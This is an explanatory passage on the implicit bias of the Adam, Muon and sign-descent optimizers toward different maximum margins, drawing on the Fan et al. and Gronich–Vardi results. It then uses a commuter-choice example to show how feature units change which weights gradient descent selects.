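Adam and Muon are newer optimizers that are now standard for training large models. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so when the gradient changes slowly, each weight's update is close to plus or minus the step size. Soudry and colleagues found that gradient descent approached the ordinary maximum margin on a small dataset, but Adam had not reached it after two million epochs. Muon updates whole weight matrices. It averages past gradients, then changes the resulting matrix so that it stretches every direction it acts on equally.

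In *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) study linear models that classify among several labels and are trained with the cross-entropy loss. They prove that sign descent and Adam tend to the largest margin relative to the largest absolute weight. Spectral descent, which is Muon without the averaging, tends to the largest margin relative to the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector.

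The proofs assume that some weights separate the data, that the features are bounded, and that the step size decays to zero but not too fast. For Adam, they also assume that the initial slopes are nonzero and that the running average of the slopes has a short enough memory compared with the running average of their squares. With suitable step sizes, the gap to the largest margin after t steps shrinks roughly like 1/√t for sign descent and 1/t^(1/3) for Adam. Both rates are much faster than the 1/log t rate of gradient descent with a fixed step size.

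The result for Adam also sets its stability constant, a tiny number that software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, to zero. In simulations with five labels and 25 features, Fan and colleagues find that a nonzero constant eventually changes the outcome. Adam first approaches the largest margin in its own norm. After about 10,000 steps, the slopes become small compared with the constant, and the weights start to drift towards the ordinary maximum margin. The drift starts earlier if the constant is larger. Fan and colleagues argue that practical training usually ends before this happens, since the default constant is about 10⁻⁸. If so, the stopping time determines which limit Adam approaches as well as how close it gets.

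Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend these results to networks in which multiplying every parameter by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. As with a weighted sum, rescaling the parameters doesn't change which label scores highest, so only their direction matters. They prove that Adam's limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin relative to the largest absolute parameter. For Muon, the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix replaces the largest absolute parameter. If Muon trains the matrices and Adam the remaining parameters, as is common, the margin is relative to a combination of the two norms, whose relative weight depends on the ratio of the step sizes.

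These conclusions are weaker than those for linear models. A direction can satisfy the first-order conditions without having the largest margin, just as a flat spot on a hillside may not be the summit. The theorem also assumes two labels, infinitesimally small steps, a decaying step size and no stability constant. It requires a smooth network, which excludes the common ReLU activation (zero for negative inputs, unchanged for positive ones). Most importantly, it assumes that the parameters converge in direction and that their limit separates the data.

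Gronich and Vardi test the theory on two-layer networks that classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even. As predicted, a normalized form of gradient descent reaches the largest margin relative to ordinary length, Muon relative to its spectral norm, and Adam and a version of sign descent with averaging relative to the largest parameter. The same pattern appears in ReLU networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. The direction of the parameters barely changed during the second half of every run, which makes the convergence assumption plausible for these small networks but doesn't establish it for larger ones.

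### Maximum margin as a default

The maximum-margin vector is arguably a sensible choice for an observer who has to pick one. It lies well inside the commuter's cone, so it explains both choices clearly. Its worst-case regret is also moderate, at 0.447 compared with 0.383 for the circumcenter, because its direction, (0.8, 0.6), is at most 26.6 degrees from any consistent vector.

This is a reasonable defence of the maximum margin as a guess, but the guess depends on the units of the features, which have nothing to do with the commuter. If the observer records speed in tenths of a point, the ring road's advantage becomes (20, 1), and gradient descent tends to the direction (20, 1). A weight of 20 on each tenth of a point is a weight of 200 on each point, so the ratio θ₂/θ₁ in the original units falls from 0.5 to 0.005. The next table gives this ratio for three ways of recording speed.

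| Optimizer | Speed in tens of points | Speed in points | Speed in tenths of a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent | 50 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| sign descent | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| coordinate descent | only savings matter | 0 | 0 |

All of these weights explain the choice of the ring road. Gradient descent selects weights that make one point of savings worth anywhere from 50 points of speed to 0.005 points of speed, depending only on how the observer wrote down the data.

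The effect of units is again hard to see with the two original mornings, because unit margins lead to a ratio of 0.75 in the limit whatever the units. Before the limit, the units do affect the ratio. With speed in tenths, the first step of gradient descent gives a ratio of 0.02 in the original units, far outside the cone. If the noise acts on the weights, the limit also depends on the units, because the incenter does.

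Analysts often divide each feature by its standard deviation to avoid arbitrary units. This makes the answer reproducible, but the standard deviation depends on which menus the observer recorded. Two commuters with the same tastes would get different estimated weights if one faced a wider range of speeds. Standardizing is worthwhile if a feature's spread is related to how much people care about it, and the observer would need other evidence to establish that.

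Good performance on test data can support the maximum margin over the incenter only if the test includes menus for which the two predict different choices, such as the bus and the taxi. Fan and colleagues leave it to future work to find when Adam's kind of margin predicts better, and Gronich and Vardi leave open when deliberately choosing an optimizer would improve predictions.
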